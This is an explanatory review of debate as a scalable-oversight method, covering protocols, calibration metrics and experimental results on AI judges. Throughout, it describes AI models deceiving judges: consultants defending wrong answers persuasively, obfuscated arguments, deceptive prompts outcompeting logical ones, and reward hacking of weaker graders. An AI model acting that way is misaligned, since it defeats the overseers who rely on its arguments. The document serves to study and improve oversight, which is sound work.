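# How debate protocols affect the accuracy and confidence of AI judges

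## How a debate before an AI judge works and how its effect is measured

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure for checking answers. Two AI models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person, but in many recent experiments it is another AI model, usually weaker than the debaters. Researchers test whether this judge picks the right answer more often after a debate than it does alone or after hearing only one side.

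The procedure addresses a problem in how developers train models. Part of that training involves grading a model's outputs and pushing the model towards the ones that score well. People do the grading in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another model does it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Either way, the grader must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, pointed out that when human graders can't, RLHF merely trains models to sound truthful. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the same problem with AI graders: the model in training learns to exploit the grader's systematic errors (known as reward hacking), and this gets worse when the grader is weaker than the model. Developers may well end up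 using weaker graders, since the previous generation of models is an obvious candidate to grade the next.

The general problem is called scalable oversight. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described it in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* as supervising a system on a task that the supervisor can't perform.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models on a zero-sum game. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and declares the winner to be the model that gave the most true and useful information. After training, a developer can use a model's opening answer without holding the debate.

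The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the best strategy for both models should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a capable opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards it. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one model sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The models have followed a single line of objections to a point the judge can settle, without the judge surveying everything relevant to beaches, prices and temperatures.

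They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model may hand H a proposed solution x to check, H can settle the larger class NP, where the answer is yes when some x makes H accept. Now add an opponent who tries to knock x down with a reply y. The condition for a yes becomes

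$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

so Alice wins only if her x survives every possible reply. Letting the two alternate for a polynomial number of turns takes the judge up to PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can reject a false answer to a question it couldn't settle alone. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge can reject a false total by doing some addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

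The theorem assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for human judges and trained models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) noted that the original scheme also assumes the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and it introduced protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified and named in 2020. The dishonest debater builds a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest one can't find a short rebuttal. Even without obfuscation, a judge that already believes a falsehood can go wrong, because the rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

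In the 2018 game, each model picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experimenters instead use an *assigned debate*, in which they tell each side which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues also did this in a small trial with images of handwritten digits. They reasoned that if the side defending the truth beats every liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to win would become honest.

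### One question under three protocols

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote a hundred two-option items about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One item is about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft in 2000. The options are that it happened on (A) a commercial flight or (B) a test flight that showed such aircraft to be unworkable. The correct answer is A.

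Under *direct judgement*, which some papers call the naive judge or direct QA, the judge sees only the question and the two options. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) prompted the judge to reason step by step and to choose an option even when unsure. A judge will pick A if it remembers the accident from its training data, and otherwise has to guess.

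Under *consultancy*, the judge also hears from one other model, the consultant, which the experimenter has told to argue for one of the options. No one argues against the consultant. If its option is B, it might write that the aircraft belonged to an experimental programme and that the crash ended it. In the usual version, the judge then asks a question, perhaps about who was on board, and the consultant answers in the way that best supports B. The judge chooses after a fixed number of rounds. In their experiments, Khan and colleagues tell the judge in its prompt that the consultant may be arguing for the correct or the incorrect answer, without revealing which.

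In an assigned debate, the judge reads a transcript in which one debater defends A and the other B, and the judge knows who defends which. The debater for A can point to the paying passengers and challenge the other side to name the test programme, and the debater for B must reply or leave the challenge unanswered. Both may reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only the finished arguments. Khan and colleagues gave each debater up to 150 words per round and each consultant up to 300, so that the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds in either format. Without such a limit, a debate would contain more text than a consultancy, and AI judges tend to favour longer arguments.

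When debaters take *simultaneous* turns, both write their arguments for a round at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. When they take *sequential* turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before answering it, and so also gets the last word. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that sequential ones can bias a judge towards the second speaker. Even with simultaneous turns, the judge has to read one argument first, so experimenters often present each debate a second time with the positions swapped.

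Some protocols let the models choose their side. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses *proposer-critic debate*, in which both models choose their position. The proposer works out its own solution to a problem, the critic decides whether to agree or object, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The two models can therefore end up on the same side, as in the 2018 game.

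The word "debate" also refers to a different method that has no outside judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a version in which several copies of a model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise until they settle on a common answer. No copy has a side to defend. A better joint answer is evidence about how models improve by pooling their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a weaker model could have picked out the right answer from the arguments, which is the question that matters for oversight.

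### What each comparison isolates

A judge's accuracy after a debate does not by itself show how much the debate helped. A judge that picks the right option 80% of the time might have answered most of the questions correctly without the debate.

The effect of debate can be measured by comparing it with direct judgement, in which the same model answers the same questions without seeing the arguments. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2024 study, regard a clear win over direct judgement as the strong evidence for debate, since there is little reason to run a protocol that can't beat the unaided judge. The comparison doesn't show which part of debate caused the difference, because debate gives the judge a stronger model's knowledge, more text to read and two opposing positions all at once. The same researchers also suspect that ordinary training prepares models far better for answering questions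 than for weighing a dispute. If so, a poor result under debate might partly reflect the judge's lack of practice.

In consultancy, the judge also receives arguments from a stronger model. Comparing debate with consultancy, using equal amounts of text, isolates the effect of having an opponent.

This comparison depends on making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced the practice and gave two reasons. First, each option in an assigned debate has an advocate, so a judge learns nothing from the mere fact that an option is being defended. A judge could score 100% by blindly agreeing with consultants who were always right, but only 50%, the same as a coin toss, if the consultants were wrong on half the questions. Second, Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert model tries to win approval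 and the human has no grounds for trusting it.

Experimenters usually run the consultancy twice per question, once with the consultant defending each option, and average the results. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant defends the correct answer and 25% when the consultant defends the wrong one. Its accuracy under consultancy is the average, 60%, and the 70-point gap shows how readily it accepts the consultant's answer.

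This design may make the baseline too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own results in 2024, and Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would reject makes consultancy artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, which differs from debate only in lacking a critic. But a judge's score in open consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. If the consultant is right 80% of the time, a judge that always agrees scores 80% without detecting any errors. Open consultancy is therefore closer to how a developer would consult a model, while the assigned version is a harsher test of whether a judge can resist a bad argument.

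In the remaining comparison, one judge answers a question, reads a debate about it, then answers again. Carro and colleagues use this design and treat the first answer as equivalent to direct judgement. The design shows the direction of each change, which overall accuracy can hide. If a judge gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after the debates, it may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected twenty errors and abandoned twenty correct answers, which would be much more worrying. Comparing the answers before and after distinguishes these cases. It can't show by itself that the opposition between two debaters caused the changes, because reading any new text, or just answering a second time, might change some answers. To test that, researchers also need to measure judges before and after a consultancy.

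A judge's answers sometimes change by chance too, so Carro and colleagues use McNemar's test, a paired test. It excludes questions the judge got right both times or wrong both times and counts the switches in each direction, for example fifteen from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. It then gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if switches in either direction were equally likely.

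### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. With two options and a balanced set of questions, guessing gives 50%. A judge that approves every proposed answer can still have high accuracy if most of those answers are correct, so Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

*Confidence* is the probability or rating that the judge attaches to its verdict. It matters because a developer might accept verdicts above some confidence threshold and send the rest to a person for review. Researchers obtain confidence from AI judges in two ways.

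One way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for it. Carro and colleagues have their judges give a number from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). Such *stated confidence* is easy to collect from any model, but the rating isn't quite a probability. A judge choosing between two options should think its choice is at least 50% likely to be right, since otherwise it would choose the other, yet it can still report a confidence of 30.

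The other way is to read the confidence off the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that it might write next. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reply with only A or B and took the logarithms of the probabilities of those two tokens, here written $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. They then rescaled the pair to add up to one:

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}.$$

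For instance, if the log probabilities are −0.1 for A and −2.3 for B, the *token-probability confidence* in A is 90%. The method requires access to these log probabilities, which developers don't always provide. It can also measure the judge under slightly different conditions from those in which it gives its verdicts. Khan and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before giving an ordinary verdict, but asked it to answer immediately with a letter when they measured probabilities.

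*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure the mismatch over a whole set, researchers commonly use the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopts as its main measure. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence; *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), for example, uses ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

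$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of verdicts. A score of zero means perfect calibration, but a perfectly calibrated judge can still be useless, such as one that decides by coin toss and always reports 50% confidence.

The *Brier score* is the average of $(p-y)^2$ over all verdicts, where $p$ is the confidence in the chosen answer and $y$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

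If a judge gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and seven are right, its accuracy is 70% and its calibration gap is 20 points of overconfidence. Each right verdict adds $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ to the Brier total and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.5, which averages to a score of 0.25 over the ten verdicts. A judge that answered 50% every time would get the same score, so the three confident errors cancelled out the benefit of being right more often than chance. If the judge had reported 70% each time, the same ten verdicts would have scored 0.21.

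When every verdict carries the same confidence $p$ and accuracy is $a$, the Brier score splits neatly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=(p-a)^2+a(1-a).$$

The first part is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.04 in the example. The second depends only on accuracy and is 0.21. Khan and colleagues interpreted their human judges' lower Brier scores under debate as a sign of better calibration, but those judges were also more accurate, and higher accuracy can lower the score even if the calibration gap doesn't change.

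Accuracy and confidence also don't have to change together. In consultancies with human judges, Carro and colleagues found that confidence rose but accuracy did not improve. The table shows two invented judges who each answer the same ten questions before and after reading arguments.

| | Right out of ten | Confidence in each verdict | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, before | 8 | 70% | 10 points too low | 0.17 |
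| First judge, after | 7 | 90% | 20 points too high | 0.25 |
| Second judge, before | 6 | 90% | 30 points too high | 0.33 |
| Second judge, after | 7 | 70% | none | 0.21 |

After the arguments, both judges have seven of ten answers right. The second judge's accuracy has risen, and its confidence has fallen to match it. The first judge has one fewer correct answer than before, but its confidence has risen. A developer who accepted only verdicts above 85% confidence would have accepted none of the first judge's answers before the arguments and all ten afterwards, including the three wrong ones.

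## Accuracy when the debaters have read a text the judge cannot see

Debate with AI judges has produced its best results on reading tests in which the debaters can see a story and the judge cannot. This *information gap* stands in for a future in which models know things that their supervisors don't. The gap is easy to create, because an experimenter can use the same model in every role and leave the story out of the judge's prompt.

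### The reading experiment of 2024

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only questions about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most plausible. General knowledge is little help with such questions, and the debater defending the wrong answer has some basis for an argument.

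A debater could still invent a passage, since the judge can't look it up. A program therefore compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. The prompt told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges still sometimes believed unverified ones.

Each debate ran for three rounds within the 900-word limit, and both debaters wrote simultaneously in each round. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants, and Khan and colleagues strengthened it with *best-of-16 sampling*. The model wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy, which like the judge hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge.

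| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge has read the story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the QuALITY paper and covers the harder questions in its dataset. The AI judge's 48% is no better than a coin toss, so the judge could not answer from memory. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge with the story, while consultancy closed about 13%.

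This comparison used only 47 questions, so each one changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. Khan and colleagues repeated it with 400 questions and several AI judges, and every judge was more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Stronger judges gained more from debate than weaker ones did, but were barely more accurate under consultancy.

The human judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that disproved it. When questioning turned up nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or none existed. In a debate, the other side has also read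 the story and can produce the missing passage. But in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

Quotations also helped AI judges. Khan and colleagues let the debaters and consultants use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free argument made it easier for the side defending the wrong answer to mislead the judge.

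Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the published code again with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and without best-of-16 sampling. The judge answered 16 of 40 questions correctly on its own, 33 after a debate and 34 when it had read the story. With a consultant, it got 39 right when the consultant defended the correct answer and 13 when the consultant defended the wrong one. (Fleming gives the consultancy average as 57.5%, but those two counts average to 65%.)

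The improvement over direct judgement is too large to be chance. Debate and reading the story scored within one question of each other, but with 40 questions the standard error of the debate score is about six points, so the true gap could be larger. Fleming used the same code and judge model as the original study, so the replication shows that the result can be reproduced but not that it extends to other judges or texts.

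### Why persuasive debaters help and persuasive consultants don't

Training models to win debates will make them more persuasive, which would defeat the purpose if it also made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues tested whether it does, using a measure of persuasiveness that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

They began with the *win rate*, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters met twice on every question, with the sides swapped, and Khan and colleagues averaged the results. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with frequency

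$$\bar{\omega}_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

A debater with a 100-point advantage should win 64% of the time.

Khan and colleagues built the tournament's twenty debaters from four language models, with different amounts of sampling or with a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. Besides an overall rating, each debater received separate ratings for defending the correct answer, $E^C$, and the wrong one, $E^I$. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

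The advantage determines how accurate the judge will be. When two copies of the same debater meet, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so the rating formula gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

With no advantage for the correct side, accuracy is 50%, however skilled the debaters are. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%. Greater persuasiveness therefore helps the judge only if it helps the correct side more than the wrong one. On a separate set of questions, Khan and colleagues found a strong correlation between a debater's overall rating and the judge's accuracy. The trend was the same with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, though both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. The stronger debaters also used longer quotations, and a larger share of them were genuine, which would favour the side that the story supports.

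With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve. Sampling many arguments also gives a model more chances to produce a deceptive one.

Part of the fall follows from arithmetic. Each consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so one that wins 90% of its cases must win at least 80% of those in which it is wrong. The judge can then be right at most 60% of the time. As the win rate approaches 100%, accuracy must approach 50%. Debate between two copies has no such ceiling, because one copy always wins and that copy could always be the one defending the correct answer. The danger is still real, because a model that learns to win approval without an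 opponent would push its win rate toward 100%.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar link between ratings and accuracy with a newer family of models, Qwen 2.5. They kept the model fixed and changed its instructions, starting with 35 short prompts in seven groups, including flattery, lying and appeals to logic. In each of twenty generations, they held a tournament, discarded the lower-rated half of each group and had a model write variations on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.89.

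That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from ten questions and one of the seven groups consisted of deliberately inept debaters. Reedi and colleagues kept that group bad by discarding its best debaters, and including very poor debaters makes a strong correlation much easier to get. In another run, with 100 questions, the prompts that encouraged deception overtook the logical ones in the last two generations. So a judge can be more accurate with higher-rated debaters overall even though some of the most successful tactics are dishonest.

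### Training models to win debates

Training gives a debater more opportunity to find weaknesses in the judge than best-of-N sampling, which only selects from what the model can already write. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) made an early attempt to train debaters, using versions of Claude 2 and QuALITY passages hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The judge then scored each answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded the winning argument by the difference between the scores and penalised the losing one by the same amount. Radhakrishnan meanwhile trained the judge to predict the correct answers.

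On 500 questions that neither model had trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A blind judge, which trained on the same answers but saw only the questions and options, stayed at about 67%. That is well above chance, so it must have been possible to guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions. Compared with the blind judge, the debates added about 6 points at the start of training and nearly 11 at the end.

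The improvement came from training the judge rather than the debaters. Radhakrishnan calculated each accuracy figure over debaters of all strengths, so only the judge differed between the figures. The debaters learned to win more often, but their ratings were not strongly related to the judge's accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that a fixed judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before the experiment, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this step, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

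The debaters learned by *self-play*, that is, by debating copies of themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and continued the debate from both. The reward for a speech was the average confidence that the judge ended up having in that side. The correct answer played no part in the reward. The researchers then used a form of direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses. The standard method records only which response was better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ with rewards $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

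$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\bigl(\gamma\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is a preference of about 80%. If the figures are 52% and 50%, the target is only about 53%, so near-ties have little influence on what the model learns.

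The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% afterwards. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically clear gain but a small one for such a large improvement in debating skill.

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The judge's rate of agreement with them rose from 36% to about 50%, but its accuracy didn't change. Accuracy had fallen in Khan and colleagues' study, but perhaps these consultants never won often enough for the arithmetic ceiling to matter.

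By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted less. Of what consultants quoted in their second speech, 98% had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Win rates with this judge and the original one had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. In later work, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning and found that validation accuracy stayed at its peak as training continued.

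### How much of the gain comes from opposition

In a debate, unlike in an ordinary consultancy, the judge hears a case for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and can see how each side responds to the other. Arnesen and colleagues designed two further baselines to separate the effects of these differences.

In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average its probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, and B a 60% chance after reading the case for B. It has agreed with both consultants, so one of its verdicts must be wrong. But a 60% chance for B leaves 40% for A, so A's average is 60% and the combined verdict is A. Averaging cancels out the judge's general tendency to agree, so the combined verdict depends on which case it found stronger.

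In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The same trained consultants as before write the speeches.

| | Judge accuracy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | A case for one answer |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and training against an opponent |

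The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Seven of those points came from letting the judge compare both cases, and at most two came from rebuttal. Those two may instead have come from training, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants hadn't. Arnesen and colleagues also ran single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, and the judge was just as accurate as in two-turn debates.

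The transcripts do contain exchanges that look like rebuttals. In one debate, the question is why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build up a community. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading its quotation. A judge who cannot see the story can hardly check these accusations and may well rely on the quotations instead.

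This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which held that honesty has an advantage because lies can be refuted. However, the debaters may have lacked skill. They were small models, and Khan and colleagues had found that inadequate replies from the side with the correct answer contributed to 26% of human judges' errors in debates. Debaters that are better at rebuttal might use the second turn more effectively. On the present evidence, an information-gap debate works mainly by giving the judge the best quotations for each side.

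### What an information gap can prove

The gain over direct judgement is therefore not surprising, since a judge that knows nothing about a story should do better once someone quotes the story to it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows how large this effect can be with newer AI judges and no debate. The judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of claim, was 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. Using a better judge made almost no difference without the document. In a second dataset, a frontier model without the document was worse at finding errors than a mid-tier model with it.

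*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises this objection to direct judgement as a baseline and proposes measuring the *agent score difference* instead. This is how much more reward a model earns under a protocol for arguing for the true answer than for arguing for the false one. For direct judgement, it equals the judge's initial log-odds for the true answer, which is zero if the judge is undecided and $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ if the judge gives that answer an 80% chance. The difference matters to developers because it shows whether training rewards a model for honesty. The gap between $E^C$ and $E^I$ in the tournament by Khan and colleagues is a similar measure.

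Consultancy is a stricter comparison for debate because the consultant has also read the story and can quote from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that debate's lead over consultancy comes from experiments in which the consultant was wrong half the time. In Fleming's results, the judge was right 97.5% of the time with a correct consultant, 32.5% with a wrong one and 82.5% after a debate. If the judge behaved the same way however often the consultant was right, consultancy would be more accurate than debate once the consultant was right in more than about 77% of cases. That threshold is very uncertain with only 40 questions, but a developer whose model is usually right and usually honest might lose accuracy by adding an opponent.

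*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used images instead of stories and let the models choose their own answers. Four small vision-language models acted as experts, and two of them debated whenever they disagreed about an image. The judge was a text-only reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It read the arguments and each expert's description of the image, but never saw the image, and no program checked the descriptions. In consultancy, a single expert defended the answer it believed.

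Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy for all four experts, but by very different margins. For the weakest expert, which was right on only 30.7% of the disputed questions, the judge reached 46.5% under consultancy and 59.3% under debate. For the strongest, the figures were 59.9% and 60.5%. Much of the advantage may come simply from adding a second model with a better answer, because a weak consultant often never mentions the correct option. Adhikari and Lapata compared the judge's accuracy with the experts' own, not with the judge's unaided accuracy, so their experiment doesn't measure any gain over direct judgement.

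Adhikari and Lapata's result suggests that debate can beat consultancy even without verified quotations. Khan and colleagues had doubted that their own findings would hold without them, because a debater could make up an alternative story in which its answer is correct. The image experiment is only a mild test of this worry, since its experts defended answers they believed and were not told to deceive. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with a false description of the image.

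A gap in access to a text is also quite different from a gap in ability. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the story. Its higher accuracy shows that a capable judge can make good use of evidence from smaller models, but not that a weak judge can follow reasoning beyond its own. A long proof or a subtle error in a program may have no single line that a debater can quote to settle the matter. For a related reason, Carro and colleagues avoided hidden texts and used stronger models as debaters and weaker ones as judges, so that the gap would include general skills such as persuasion. Khan and colleagues had also tried a gap in ability, with GPT-4 debaters and a Claude 2 judge, and the judge did no better with the debates than without them.

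## Accuracy when the judge has the same information as the debaters

If the judge can read everything the debaters can, a debate helps only by supplying reasoning or general knowledge that the judge lacks. Debate has a much weaker record in this setting. The largest comparison is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which covered questions with and without a text hidden from the judge and used about five million model outputs.

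### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave every question two answer options. In three tasks, they hid a text from the judge. Two of these were QuALITY and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and let the debaters quote from an expert's explanation of the answer.

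Five more tasks had no text to quote: GPQA without the explanations, general school and college questions (MMLU), questions that tempt models into repeating popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA), logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The options in the mathematics task were short computer programs. In one question, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to pick the program that correctly calculates how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. In the logic task, the options were chains of reasoning, and the researchers made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not". The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

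Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. Debates ran for three rounds with simultaneous turns of up to 150 words. For each turn, the model wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma was the weakest judge, Pro 1.5 was the strongest, and the other two were about equal.

The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy under direct judgement, excluding the image questions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the protocol had no effect on accuracy.

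| Judge | Debate with a hidden text | Debate with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden from the judges, three of the four did better after a debate, so the QuALITY result extends to other texts and models. But every judge, even Gemma, did best when it read the text itself. On the image questions, which only Pro 1.5 could judge, accuracy did not clearly differ between debate and direct judgement (p = 0.11).

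Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The evidence is weaker for the image questions, because the study's main text reports consultancy as significantly worse, but an appendix lists these questions as the only type of task without a clear difference between the two.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results from two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so its result has little relevance to scalable oversight. They conclude that debate has at most a small advantage over direct judgement. Discounting Pro 1.5 is reasonable, and Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit when the judge and debaters were the same model. Discounting Gemma is harder to justify, because the purpose of debate is to help weak judges.

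The one positive result may also be due to chance. If debate had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The four models are now old, but Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that, with newer models, weaker AI judges still did not correct their judgements through debate.

The choice of wrong answers may have made debate look less helpful. For multiple-choice questions, Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a random wrong one, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the most plausible wrong one. A random wrong answer is often easy to reject, so the judge needs less help.

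A debater's correct refutation doesn't help if the judge can't recognise it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Pro 1.5, as judge, gave the wrong verdict, twelve from the logic task and twelve from TruthfulQA. In eleven of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater defending the wrong answer found a reading that supported it.

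### When a debater defends the answer it believes

Kenton and colleagues also measured open consultancy and open debate. The model itself chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the correct ones.

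Overall accuracy depends on how often the model chooses correctly. Suppose it does so on a share $q$ of questions, and the judge is right with frequency $r$ on those questions and $w$ on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=q\,r+(1-q)\,w.$$

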